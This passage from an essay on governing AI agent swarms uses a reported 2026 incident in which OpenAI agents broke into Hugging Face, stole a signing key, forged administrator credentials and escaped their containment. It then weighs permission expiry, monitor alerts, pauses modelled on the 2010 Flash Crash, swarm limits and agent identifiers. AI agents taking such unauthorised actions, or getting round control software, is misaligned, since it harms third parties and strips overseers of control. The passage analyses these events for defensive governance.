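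The protection depends on the resource checking the permissions, because an agent that checks its own permission can skip the check. Hugging Face's servers did not check whether OpenAI had authorised a request, and they accepted login credentials that users had exposed online. The key that signs permissions also needs protection, because an agent that obtained it could issue itself a new permission every minute. According to OpenAI, agents obtained the signing key of the shared software store on 13 July and forged administrator credentials.

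When a permission expires, that doesn't undo what an agent has already done. The store may have accepted an hour-long job just before the permission expired, and a payment already on its way will still arrive. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if agents have moved only half of a hospital's records to a new system. Designers therefore have to divide the work into short steps that each leave the system in a safe state.

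Someone also has to decide whether to renew the agents' permissions, and no person can judge 700 requests a minute. A program can renew permissions automatically, but unless it checks what the agents are doing, it protects only against a loss of contact, not against bad behaviour.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Financial exchanges have long used automatic pauses to control trading programs that belong to many firms. One such pause interrupted the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later published a joint reconstruction of the crash.

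At 2:32 pm, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

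At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because waiting orders could have pushed the price outside a set range. Pressure to sell eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise, although the selling program ran until about 2:51. The exchange could halt trading by not matching orders, without having to persuade the firms to stop their programs.

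It is plausible that the pause caused the recovery, because the price had been falling steeply until trading stopped. One event is not enough to prove this, since buyers might have returned anyway.

The pause covered the futures contract but not the shares of individual companies, which traded on other exchanges. Many firms had programmed their own systems to pause after sudden price changes. This protected each firm, but together the pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. Some shares sold for a cent or less and others for $100,000.

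The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. That June, the regulators began introducing trading pauses for individual shares across every US exchange, which required a common rule and someone with the power to impose it. Neither remedy would have been enough at Hugging Face, because nobody can undo the copying of private data, and agents that still have the same goal can resume an attack after five seconds.

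### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter rules for its agents. Its monitors now page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous behaviour in a model's reasoning. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

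In July, OpenAI resumed its tests before it understood the wider implications of the message board. Under the new rule, doubt about a severe alert is a reason to pause. Naming the people who can stop a run also makes responsibility easier to trace, provided they receive the information.

However, software can do a lot in 30 minutes. If 700 agents each act every two seconds, they take 630,000 actions before the deadline. The real attack was much slower. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of about 80 per half hour. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's figure of "tens of thousands of automated actions". Some periods were busier than the average, and an investigation may not recover every action. More importantly, a single action can copy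 a password, so the deadline should depend on how quickly agents can do irreversible harm.

OpenAI eventually aims to shut down the most dangerous activity automatically. This would remove the delay but make false alarms more disruptive. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day and wrongly gives a severe alert for one in 10,000. It would cause ten needless shutdowns a day, or about 300 for each real emergency if emergencies happen once a month. Staff with deadlines might then make the monitor less sensitive. Shutting down only the suspicious run would reduce the disruption, but in July this would have left the message board in place for other agents.

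OpenAI has accepted at least one costly interruption, a two-week pause in AI training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development because of safety concerns. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy required a pause.

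In July the company also had a last resort. The models' weights (the numbers that make up a neural network) stayed on its own computers, and Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that someone could have located those computers. This would be much harder with models that anyone can download and run, and OpenAI expects some of these to be similarly capable soon.

### Limits on numbers and rules for shared places

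In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) proposes outlawing large swarms, arguing that agents need a person who follows what they do and that a person can do this only for a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". This is close to the fan-out of 11 in the earlier example, but that figure depends on the times chosen. If the agents needed a minute of attention every two hours, the fan-out would be 121.

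A ban would also have prevented useful work. Davenport acknowledges that OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but adds that OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had used data from a researcher close to a solution. A more basic difficulty is defining a swarm. A law covering only agents deliberately launched as a team would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had launched them separately. A useful limit would therefore have to cover all agents that share a resource.

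In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that training each model well is necessary but not enough, because well-behaved agents may lose out to others. They want people to invest as seriously in governing the conditions and incentives under which agents interact. As an analogy, they describe a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten continue and return with a full catch. If nobody punishes the ten, fewer boats may turn back the next time.

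*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that agents on the open internet have no shared rules and no common way to settle disputes. Online platforms could provide some of what is missing by setting rules for how agents interact, requiring them to disclose information and penalising manipulation.

But a platform's rules constrain only the agents that cannot get around them. OpenAI owned the environment where its agents met in July, and the agents still broke into the software that was supposed to contain them. Governing the environment therefore depends on the security of the programs that enforce the rules. It can still help with agents that respond to penalties, as the fishing boats would, and it can limit the damage one bad agent does to others.

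It is also unclear who should govern the agents. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks that a few platforms will probably control their own agents tightly, while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli prefers the arrangement found in markets, where different institutions hold different powers. Baronchelli also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right, which is a practical test of tracing. However, institutions with separate powers must still coordinate in an emergency, and the Flash Crash showed what can happen when only one exchange pauses.

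### Identifiers, incident reports and international agreement

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that current tools for managing agents are largely insufficient. One possible addition is a digital identifier for each agent, which would let a website find out who is responsible for a request. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the US standards agency NIST named agent identity, authorisation and security as priority areas in February 2026.

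In July, agents adopted digital signatures, which Morris (2026) calls identity badges in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*. These signatures showed only who had sent a message, not whether the sender had the authority to give an order. Attackers can also steal an identifier or go without one, so websites would have to reject agents that lack one and find a way to tell those agents from human visitors.

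Companies can also warn each other by sharing incident reports. In July, technology executives demanded more information about the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) records that OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences and to release the details of the attack for others to study. The technical report appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

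Earlier warnings might have helped. Davenport lists two other break-ins by OpenAI agents in May, at the software-sharing site RubyGems and a German programming site, and criticises the company for reporting such cases very slowly. However, attackers can also use a detailed report to exploit a weakness that other companies have not yet repaired. The store's software came from an outside supplier, so its flaws could have affected the supplier's other customers. A company can reduce this risk by privately warning the supplier and likely victims, and publishing the technical details only after the repair, but it then decides for itself who is a likely victim.

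Some proposals go beyond individual companies and countries. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to deliberately pace automated AI development. Any such agreement has to deal with secret violations, because a country that continues while others slow down may gain an advantage, and software is easier to hide than physical equipment.

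The debate on autonomous weapons also shows that states may agree on a principle without knowing how to apply it. The International Committee of the Red Cross saw broad agreement among states on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons, and by November 2015 nine states had called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven found in 2018 that policy-makers did not know which rules to write because they still lacked a detailed account of what such control meant. Narrower promises would be easier to check. For example, companies could agree that their servers will refuse expired permissions and that someone will be available at any hour to answer another company's request to stop, and inspectors could test both.
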